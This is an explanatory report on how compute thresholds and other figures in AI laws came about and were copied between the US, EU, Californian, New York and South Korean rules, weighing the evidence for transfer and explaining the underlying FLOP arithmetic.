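# How specific numbers in AI rules get copied between jurisdictions

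## What numbers do AI rules contain, and how can copying be shown?

AI laws contain many exact figures, such as the amount of computation above which a model falls under the law, the number of days a company has to notify an authority, and the revenue below which a developer is exempt from most duties. Several of the same figures appear in the rules of different states and countries. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, for example, explained a threshold of 10^26 operations in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly by pointing to the American threshold of the same size. When one jurisdiction uses another's policy in making its own, political scientists call it "policy transfer". Because a single number is a very small piece of policy, a match is easy to spot but hard to interpret.

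Six legal texts supply most of the figures:

- The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024, is a general law on AI with special duties for the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks).
- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, made companies report on very large models to the US government.
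- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and makes developers of the largest models publish how they manage serious risks.
- New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on developers from January 2027.
- Illinois has a frontier AI law of its own, SB 315, with the same 10^26 line as the other two states.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act (some translators write "Framework Act") came into force in January 2026 and leaves many of its figures to a government decree.

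### Four kinds of figure

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". AI rules also set deadlines. A company whose model crosses the EU threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

Other numbers in AI rules are amounts of money or harm. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Some laws also set the number of deaths or amount of damage that makes an event a catastrophe.

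Finally, a law can sort AI into risk tiers, legal categories with stricter duties for more dangerous uses or models. The EU AI Act is usually said to have four, though the number depends on how the reader counts: banned uses, high-risk uses, uses that need only some disclosure, and everything else. Park (2026) points out in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that South Korea's law resembles the EU's in many ways but has no banned category.

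### What 10^26 operations means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter for regulators because it roughly tracks what a model can do and developers can estimate it before training begins. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

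For most large language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which makes 2. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, still uses the same factor.

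Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 10^26 for most purposes, though strictly it falls just under the line. The European Commission (2025), which gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose models, accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. At that precision nobody could tell which side of a 10^26 threshold this model is on. (Repeats count, incidentally. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.)

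A developer can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, or about two years at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples.

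FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make a chip's performance the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people write "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed. For example, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in 2024, described the American threshold as 10^26 calculations each second. A machine that fast would need about 320 billion A100s and would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in one second.

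The mistake also turns up in more specialised writing. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, gives the Korean threshold as a number of operations per second. An English version of the ministry's own press release has "per second" in the main text and the correct total in its attachment. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* manages both in one sentence, where it expands FLOPs as a rate and then defines it as a total. (Regulators do sometimes mean a speed. The 2023 US order had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.)

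Even if a legislature copies "10^26" exactly and gets the unit right, it can end up with a somewhat different threshold, because laws can count different computation toward the total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model. The EU's total can include computation spent on generating artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the computation for all 100 counted. Heim and Koessler would leave out everything after the main training run, because the research that links compute to performance concerns that run.

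### Evidence of copying

In this report, stated copying is copying that the adopting body or its drafters acknowledge, in writing or on the record. Inferred copying is copying that an observer concludes from matching wording, timing or shared drafters, without such an acknowledgement. Some of these kinds of evidence support the inference much better than others.

An official acknowledgement is the best available evidence of copying, but it can leave the source unclear. The Korean ministry referred to a US standard in the body of its press release and to California's act in the attachment, so it is not immediately clear which American text officials were following. An acknowledgement shows that officials knew of the foreign figure and thought it worth citing, but they may have already chosen the number for other reasons and cited the foreign rule to defend it.

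The next kind of evidence is a shared error or an odd piece of wording. Two people can describe something correctly without sharing a source, but if they make the same peculiar mistake, they probably have one in common. The Commission's guidelines contain a mistake that could be used this way. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their formula works when a model's *width* (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it) exceeds one twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. In a footnote, the Commission repeats the one twelfth but applies it to the model's *number of parameters*. Language models always meet that condition, since they have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and even for a model that reads a million tokens at once, one twelfth is only about 83,000. The Commission cites the 2020 paper, so we know its source. If another regulator's guidance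 contained the same garbled condition, the regulator would very likely have taken it, directly or indirectly, from the Commission.

A shared error is evidence of copying only if people are unlikely to make it independently. Mistakenly writing "per second" doesn't qualify, because anyone who half-remembers what FLOPS stands for could do that without copying.

Odd wording can show copying in the same way. The EU calls the category of permitted AI with the strictest rules "high-risk". South Korean legislators used that term too until late 2024, when they changed it to "high-impact", which Park traces to a Canadian bill that never became law. Without that change, a reader comparing the Korean and European laws would have had little reason to look at Canada.

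Ordinary matching text is weaker evidence, though long matches can still be convincing. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", in the words of the California State Assembly's analysis. SB 53 has the same phrase. The EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so the shared words "integer or" are slight evidence of copying. The match in New York is much longer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version replaced much of the state's own text with California's. Matching text alone cannot show which legislature wrote a clause first, or whether both took it from somewhere else.

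A shared drafter or lobbyist shows that copying would have been easy. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, which offers a simple explanation for their matching thresholds. Advocacy groups can provide a similar link across borders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported SB 1047 and has pressed for AI safety rules in other parts of the world, as ABC News noted. This doesn't show that the institute supplied any particular number. Better evidence would be a draft, a letter or testimony containing the figure.

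Timing is the weakest evidence of copying, but people often rely on it. The same ABC News article described the EU as following in Biden's footsteps, apparently because the AI Act came after the executive order and also had a compute threshold, though one ten times lower. Timing can mislead because a law has several dates. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it in December, and amendments became law in March 2026. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Someone who compared only the June and September dates would conclude that California had followed New York, when much of New York's final text came from California. Dates are more useful for ruling copying out, because nobody can copy a figure that did not yet exist, at least in a draft.

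### Other explanations for a match

Two rules can match because both copied an older one. If California and South Korea each took 10^26 from the 2023 executive order, their laws match even though neither copied the other. The older rule can also be domestic. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, with annual sales of more than 1 trillion won as one of the triggers. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that the requirement is in line with the country's existing network and privacy laws, so the likely source is domestic and a search of foreign laws would miss it.

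Two bodies can also choose the same number independently, especially when they have the same evidence and the same aim. In its guidelines, for example, the Commission derived its own figure for roughly when a model counts as general-purpose. Officials estimated the training compute of eight models with around a billion parameters. The estimates ran from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission set its indicative threshold at 10^23. Another regulator with the same eight models could easily have chosen that threshold without reading the guidelines.

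Shared circumstances make this sort of agreement more likely than it looks. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the largest models take around 20 months to move from one power of ten to the next. If two governments write their rules within a year or so of each other, and both want a threshold just above the compute used for the largest existing models, they have a fair chance of choosing the same power of ten.

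The Commission's 10^23 also shows the pull of round numbers. Its estimates differed by a factor of almost nine, and nothing in them picks out 10^23 over, say, 2 × 10^23, except that 10^23 is easier to write down. Legislators who restrict themselves to powers of ten have few options. Suppose that two of them independently want a threshold somewhere near the largest models, and that each picks blindly from 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. They will agree one time in four. If copying would have produced a match for certain, then finding a match multiplies the odds in favour of copying by four, which is worth having but nowhere near proof. (With shared evidence, so that the choices are not really blind, the factor is smaller still.)

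Less round figures are much better evidence of copying. SB 1047 had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models, and a second law with that number would be harder to put down to coincidence than a second law with 10^26. Combinations of figures are also useful evidence. New York's amended act has both California's 10^26 and its revenue threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as identical at $500 million. Either match could be a coincidence, but coincidence is very hard to believe when both appear in a text that already shares much of its wording with California's.

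## Where did the 10^26 and 10^25 compute thresholds come from?

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared as an example in the appendix to a white paper almost four months before it became an American reporting threshold. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in the first days of December 2023, and little more than a week earlier the same clause of the draft had read 10^26.

### An example in an appendix

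*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and perhaps licensing for frontier AI, which it defined as highly capable general models that could put public safety at severe risk. The paper had 24 authors. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and was also affiliated with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Eight of the other authors listed an AI developer as an affiliation (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm), and a ninth had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, a listed author need not agree with every claim, so the paper can't be read as the companies' own proposal.

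A regulator needs to know which models a rule covers before anybody trains them, but at that stage there is no reliable way to tell whether a model will be dangerous. Appendix A discusses some ways around this. The simplest is to cover every general model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Models trained with more computation have tended to have broader and deeper abilities, so they are probably also more likely to have dangerous ones. Such a threshold is objective, a company can check it in advance, and anyone who can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply with the rules.

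Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models over time. The paper suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. It also considered a moving definition, which would cover any model likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This definition would stay current, but a regulator would have to judge which differences between two models matter, often from confidential information. The paper found none of the options fully satisfactory and did not make "a definite recommendation".

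The paper later also suggested 10^26 as a possible threshold for exemptions. Any definition would probably cover some harmless models, so the paper called for clear exemptions, such as a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP". A footnote estimated that computing alone for a training run that size would cost nearly $100 million or more, which works out to about 10^18 operations per dollar.

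Covering models above 10^26 and exempting those below it require different evidence. To cover the models above, a regulator only needs some reason to think that a few of them might be dangerous. To exempt all the models below, the regulator needs to be confident that almost none of them are. Anderljung and colleagues gave evidence that computation and ability are generally linked, but none for choosing 10^26 specifically for either purpose. They were open about this, qualifying the number with "for example" and "(say)".

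The closest thing to a reason is in the main text, where they judged that existing models did not yet seem dangerous enough to count but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be. If that is right, it makes sense to set a threshold somewhat above the largest existing models.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the models and computing clusters that companies would have to report, and it supplied figures to use in the meantime. The figure was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

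At full speed, a cluster that just met this definition would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It would need about 320,000 A100 chips. So the cluster rule covered facilities that could train a reportable model within weeks.

The order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23, has a loose precedent in the white paper. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, even those that could help someone make a pathogen more virulent, and suggested that more targeted rules might suit them better. But their appendix has no figure for such models, so the order's drafters must have taken the number from another source or worked it out themselves.

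*Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), a TIME article, gives a second-hand explanation for the 10^26 threshold. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended a briefing on the order, said an administration official told attendees that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but would probably cover the next generation of the most advanced ones.

That fits the numbers well. Henshall cites an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that GPT-4 had taken five times less computation than the threshold, or about 2 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. Epoch also found that the computation used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes

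log₂(5) × 6 months ≈ 14 months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a model that followed the trend would have crossed 10^26 around May 2024, about half a year after Biden signed the order.

A threshold of 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 would also have excluded GPT-4 and so met the official's aim, although with less margin for error in Epoch's estimate. But if the drafters wanted a power of ten, 10^26 was the only realistic choice. 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 was fifty times GPT-4's total, or nearly three years of growth in training compute.

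This makes it hard to say how much the order owes to the white paper. The link between them is inferred. Both use the same figure, the order came almost four months after the paper, and it created roughly what the paper had called for, which was reporting requirements that would let governments see what frontier developers were doing. The paper also thanks Scharre for feedback, so at least one person at the administration's briefing already knew it, but that doesn't show whether the people who wrote the order did.

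The matching number is weak evidence that the order's drafters relied on the paper. Anyone who had Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, shared the official's aim and wanted a round number would have arrived at 10^26 without reading it. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also isn't in the paper's appendix. Still, it would be surprising if nobody involved in drafting the order had seen such a prominent proposal.

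### A lower figure from the same appendix

Not every reader of the white paper adopted its example threshold of 10^26. In October 2023 Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("global catastrophic risks") published recommendations for the EU AI Act's negotiators. Its *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) refers readers to the white paper's Appendix A for advice on defining frontier models, but proposes an initial threshold of 10^24, a hundred times lower than the appendix's example.

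Bas's argument rested mostly on how many models the threshold would cover. According to Epoch's data, only seven existing models exceeded 10^24, and all seven were arguably risky enough to deserve special attention. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover models that mattered less. Bas also expected the figure to need regular updates. It might need to fall as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for dangerous abilities, or rise as experience with existing models made it safer to monitor them less closely.

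Bas and the American official disagreed about whether a rule should apply to models already on the market, a question the EU negotiators soon had to settle. The two don't seem to have disagreed about how much computation any model had used.

### How the EU draft changed

The EU's drafts included the idea of a compute threshold before the white paper or the executive order. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, adopted on 14 June 2023, would have had a new AI Office issue guidelines on the thresholds for "a large training run", as Bas points out. The Parliament left the office to choose the number.

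The number in the final law came from the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments sit) and the Commission agree on the text of an EU law. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments. On 17 October it sent the member states' ambassadors a note with possible "landing zones" for a deal on foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), did not yet include draft wording for the landing zones.

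A week later, industry groups were already objecting to what the presidency had in mind. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a plan with three tiers. All foundation models would have some transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have more, and a separate tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many users. The amount of computation would decide which models were very capable. (The forum expands FLOPS as operations per second, so the confusion of totals with speeds was part of the EU debate from early on.)

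The forum and the three companies that signed its statement rejected this test. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), which reached the negotiators the same month, also rejected it and recommended performance tests, comparing them to crash tests for cars. These companies argued mainly about whether to use computation at all and said little about how high a threshold should be.

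The trilogue meeting on 24 October seemed to produce agreement on tiered rules for foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The strictest duties would fall on the most powerful models, most of them from developers outside Europe, and the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. The presidency followed with a draft text on 5 November. The agreement then broke down, and on 19 November the Commission circulated its own compromise, which kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk.

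On 28 November, the presidency sent the ambassadors another note with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), this time with a numerical threshold. Its compromise text presumed that a general-purpose model had "high-impact capabilities", and so posed systemic risk, if training it took more than "10~26" FLOPs. The tilde is evidently a typo for a caret, which would make the number 10^26. A second presumption applied to models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could update both thresholds as algorithms and hardware improved. On 1 December, the ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported.

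By 6 December, when the final round of talks began, the figure was 10^25. It appears in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which revises the same article. The computation is now "cumulative", and the number of business users no longer triggers a presumption. The Commission would also update the threshold by a delegated act, which gives the member states less influence.

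The December article is clearly an edited copy of the November one, because both have "point a) or paragraph 1" where the drafters must have meant "of". The December version also has a new mistake that only makes sense as a leftover from November. It lets the AI Office designate models whose impact is equivalent to "points a) and b)", which in November meant high-impact capabilities and market reach. The drafters then deleted the point on market reach, so the power to designate models became point b) and now refers partly to itself.

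Reports from the following days confirm that the threshold was lowered late in the negotiations. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed news on 7 December that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to automatically classify models above 10^25 as systemic. They reached a political agreement on the whole act on 8 December. Two days later, the German AI Association complained in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the compute threshold had been "tightened in the latest trilogue".

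### Why ten times lower?

The December text doesn't give a reason for the change. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces the deal to proposals from the Spanish presidency and the Commission, and notes that the Commission's were not public. The reasoning may therefore be in a document that outsiders hadn't seen.

At a press conference after the deal, Commission officials said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. They would not say which existing models that meant. They said companies were best placed to work it out and that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind". This explains the aim more than the number, and includes no calculation. The US government wanted to leave out the models of 2023, whereas the Commission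 apparently wanted to include at least the leading ones.

A fuller explanation may be that the EU lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 so that the presumption would cover GPT-4. Both the November and the December drafts define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. In late 2023 that meant GPT-4 or something close to it. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed it, and the AI Office would have had to bring it in by some other route, such as its number of users or an individual decision. The highest power of ten below GPT-4's total is 10^25. This account of the negotiators' reasoning is a guess, but it fits what the Commission told journalists.

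Two days after the trilogue deal on the AI Act, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that the 10^25 threshold was "too high". To Hacker's knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Most of the powerful models would therefore escape the duties to assess risks and test for dangerous behaviour, and would have to meet only minimum standards on transparency and copyright. Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, which would also cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

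Hacker also had an answer to the objection that this would burden smaller developers. A study by The Future Society, a non-profit, had put the expected cost of compliance for models of that size at roughly 1% of their total development costs. The weaker part of the case is the claim that models at 10^24 already showed systemic risks. Hacker mentions experiments in which foundation models produced illegal content, as well as the dangers of malware and biochemical terrorism, but nothing in the statement shows that these dangers begin at 10^24 and not at 10^23 or 10^25. (Hacker in fact considered open release dangerous enough at 10^23 to recommend banning it for high-performing models of that size.)

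Every 2023 threshold that came with an explanation seems to have been chosen by listing existing models by compute and deciding which ones to cover. A threshold of 10^24 covered about seven models, 10^25 covered a few, and 10^26 covered none.

### Did the EU copy the American figure?

The article in the November draft has the same 10^26 threshold as the executive order but gives no source for it, so any copying is inferred. Matching powers of ten usually prove little, but this match is better evidence than most because 10^26 didn't suit the EU's purpose. If the drafters had started from their own definition of high-impact capabilities, they would have looked up the compute used to train the most advanced models and arrived at 10^25. They had little reason to write 10^26 unless they already had the figure from somewhere else, and the obvious source was the order, which Biden had signed only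 29 days earlier.

The November figure may also have come from the white paper, whose appendix Bas had pointed out to the negotiators in October. The wording is slight evidence for this, since the appendix and the EU draft both count only floating-point operations, while the order also counts integer operations. But "FLOP" is the usual term in the field, and anyone adapting the order could have shortened its phrase. The figure probably came from the order, the white paper or both, but the drafts don't show which.

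EU negotiators appear to have chosen the 10^25 threshold in the final law to cover the leading models. The figure is not in the executive order, but the negotiators reached it by changing one digit of the existing 10^26 threshold. They kept the unit, the restriction to a power of ten and the single threshold for every kind of general-purpose model. The EU therefore did not copy the American threshold, but it did not choose its own independently either. Neither number was really an estimate of where the danger begins. Both governments set their thresholds by reference to GPT-4, with the US aiming above the compute used to train it and the EU aiming below.

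### The Commission's 2025 figures

A further threshold, for how much computation makes a model "general-purpose", came later. The AI Act's basic duties apply to all general-purpose models, but the act does not specify this amount. The December 2023 *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* suggests in a recital (an explanatory paragraph that accompanies the binding articles) that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, can be general enough to count.

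In 2025 the Commission set a compute threshold for identifying general-purpose AI models. It chose compute over a direct test of capabilities because it considered a precise list of capabilities and tasks "not feasible", according to a passage of the guidelines quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The AI Office first set out its thinking in a working document and asked for comments through a survey, as Pinsent Masons reported in *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. The draft threshold was 10^22, and meeting it created only a presumption that a model was general-purpose. In *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, De Boel, Mithal and colleagues give the example of a model that can only transcribe speech, which would not count as general-purpose however much compute went into it.

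The final guidelines of July 2025 raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes this as a sign of how quickly the criteria may change with the technology. In its announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission describes general-purpose models as those trained with over 10^23 FLOP and capable of generating language.

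The recital's billion parameters can support either figure, depending on what counts as a large amount of data. With the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D and N = 10^9,

D ≈ 10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens for the draft threshold

D ≈ 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens for the final one

The Commission's eight examples of models with around a billion parameters support the higher, final threshold. The smallest total, 7.5 × 10^22 operations, is more than seven times the draft threshold and not far below the final one. The argument is rough and depends on the negotiators' unexplained choice of a billion parameters. Readers can still follow the reasoning from the evidence to this threshold, which they cannot do for 10^25 using the 2023 drafts.

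At least one summary has attached the explanation for the 10^23 threshold to the 10^25 threshold. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) mentions the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25, then says that "this threshold" corresponds to the computation typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model of that size would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, a hundred times as many as it would need to reach 10^23. A client who took the sentence at face value would wrongly think that the EU had derived its systemic-risk threshold from the size of real models.

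The Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. Under its guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

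The Commission argues that responsibility should shift only when a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses computation as a proxy for the size of the change. This explains why there is a threshold, but not why it is a third rather than a quarter or a half. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a similar proportion, with a threshold for fine-tuned models of 3 × 10^25 operations, three tenths of its general threshold. The resemblance is too loose to show copying. California's figure was a fixed total, whereas the EU's is mainly a ratio, and two drafters who each wanted to separate a minor adjustment from a substantially new model could easily have settled on roughly a third.

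## How did 10^26 spread to US states, federal rules and South Korea?

California had a plan for a frontier AI law before there was a federal threshold to copy. In September 2023 state senator Scott Wiener published an outline, SB 294, which his office described as an intent bill, meaning one that lets legislators collect reactions before they write the full text. The outline did not define "frontier" models, according to Akin's *California Senate Bill 294*. On 30 October, President Biden signed the executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener's full bill, SB 1047, followed in early February 2024 with the same figure.

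### SB 1047 takes the federal figure

The dates suggest copying, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee also acknowledged it. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, describes the order's reporting requirements and adds that the bill "uses the same threshold". This is therefore stated copying, although the statement came from the committee and not from Wiener.

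SB 1047 also used the order's capacity figure of 10^20 operations per second to define a computing cluster. But it left out the order's lower threshold for biological models and dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre.

The committee quoted Wiener's explanation that the number covered models "larger than any model trained today". The largest existing models had used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities, so Wiener thought it prudent to test anything much larger before release. The administration official had given nearly the same reason at the briefing on the executive order, which was to leave out current models and cover the next ones, so California seems to have copied the aim along with the number.

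Like the official's explanation, the argument supports a threshold somewhere above 10^25 but not 10^26 in particular. Wiener did not claim to know where the danger began. In May, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the next generation of frontier models probably wouldn't have the hazardous capabilities either. Testing them could still make sense, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a test. But the 10^26 threshold then marked where testing would start rather than where Wiener expected a model to be dangerous.

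The bill's supporters also favoured the threshold because it would limit the duties to a few companies. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, a system at the threshold would cost more than $100 million to train, so the duties would fall on a handful of very large developers and startups would have nothing new to do. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, said at an event covered in Transformer's *Wiener* that the definition was meant to reach "a very narrow group of developers". The press release also described the future of Biden's order as in doubt and Congress as paralysed, so there was some sense in writing the order's threshold into state law in case the federal rule disappeared.

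A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that any such threshold would be "obsolete within a year". It also opposed using a model's size as a measure of risk, arguing that a small model built for a malicious purpose could do more harm than a large one.

Wiener had tried to deal with the first problem in the spring version of the bill, which also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as measured by common benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). A developer who used better algorithms to reach that level with less computation would still have been covered. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and found the definition unclear.

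By June the benchmark test had gone. The bill now covered new models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Joining the two conditions with "and" changes what the first one means:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × operations per dollar)

When a dollar buys 10^18 operations, the two conditions coincide. When a dollar buys twice as many, a 10^26 run costs only $50 million and escapes the law, and a developer has to use 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The threshold would therefore have risen as computing got cheaper. The white paper of July 2023 had suggested the reverse, a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. (The two suggestions answer different worries. A rising threshold protects small companies and a falling one keeps up with capabilities.)

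### What the committee knew in June 2024

The most candid discussion of the number is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, citing a Factorial Funds blog post about Meta's Llama 3 model. It considered it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause one of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. A 10^25 model might one day be able to, it said, as training data and model designs improved. Or models at 10^26 might turn out to be "completely harmless", and rigorously testing them might make no sense in five years, when models a thousand times larger existed.

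So the committee was unsure whether the threshold was too high or too low. It also knew about the EU's 10^25 threshold, which it called "comparable" although it is ten times lower. It left 10^26 in place and proposed letting a new state regulator change it from 2027. That is a defensible way to handle an uncertain number, but it means the committee endorsed 10^26 as a starting value rather than a finding.

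The committee had stronger doubts about the bill's other compute figure. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of what the smallest covered model would have needed in the first place. Up to that point the original developer stayed responsible. The committee compared this with what was known about fine-tuning. Leaked specifications, which it treated as roughly right, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to about 200,000 tokens:

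200,000 ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^-8

Fine-tuning on a token takes about as much computation as training on one, so a model can start to behave differently after fine-tuning that uses less than a fifty-millionth of its original training compute. The bill's cutoff was about 20 million times higher than that. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, and the lowest useful cutoff would be well above 200,000 tokens. Still, the committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range, and it had no evidence favouring 3 × 10^25. It kept that number too, subject to the same power to update it.

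Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he repeated industry's argument that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. He also wanted any such law to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how they were likely to develop.

### SB 53 keeps the number and changes the reason

After the veto, Newsom convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group advised against relying on a single threshold for every purpose and cited the EU AI Act as an example of a better approach. The Act's default test is 10^25 operations, but the regulator can also consider factors such as dataset size, benchmark results and the number of users.

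Wiener then amended SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to put the group's recommendations into law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the amended bill covered developers above 10^26 operations. This was the same figure as in the vetoed bill, although the group had cited a law with a threshold of 10^25 as an example.

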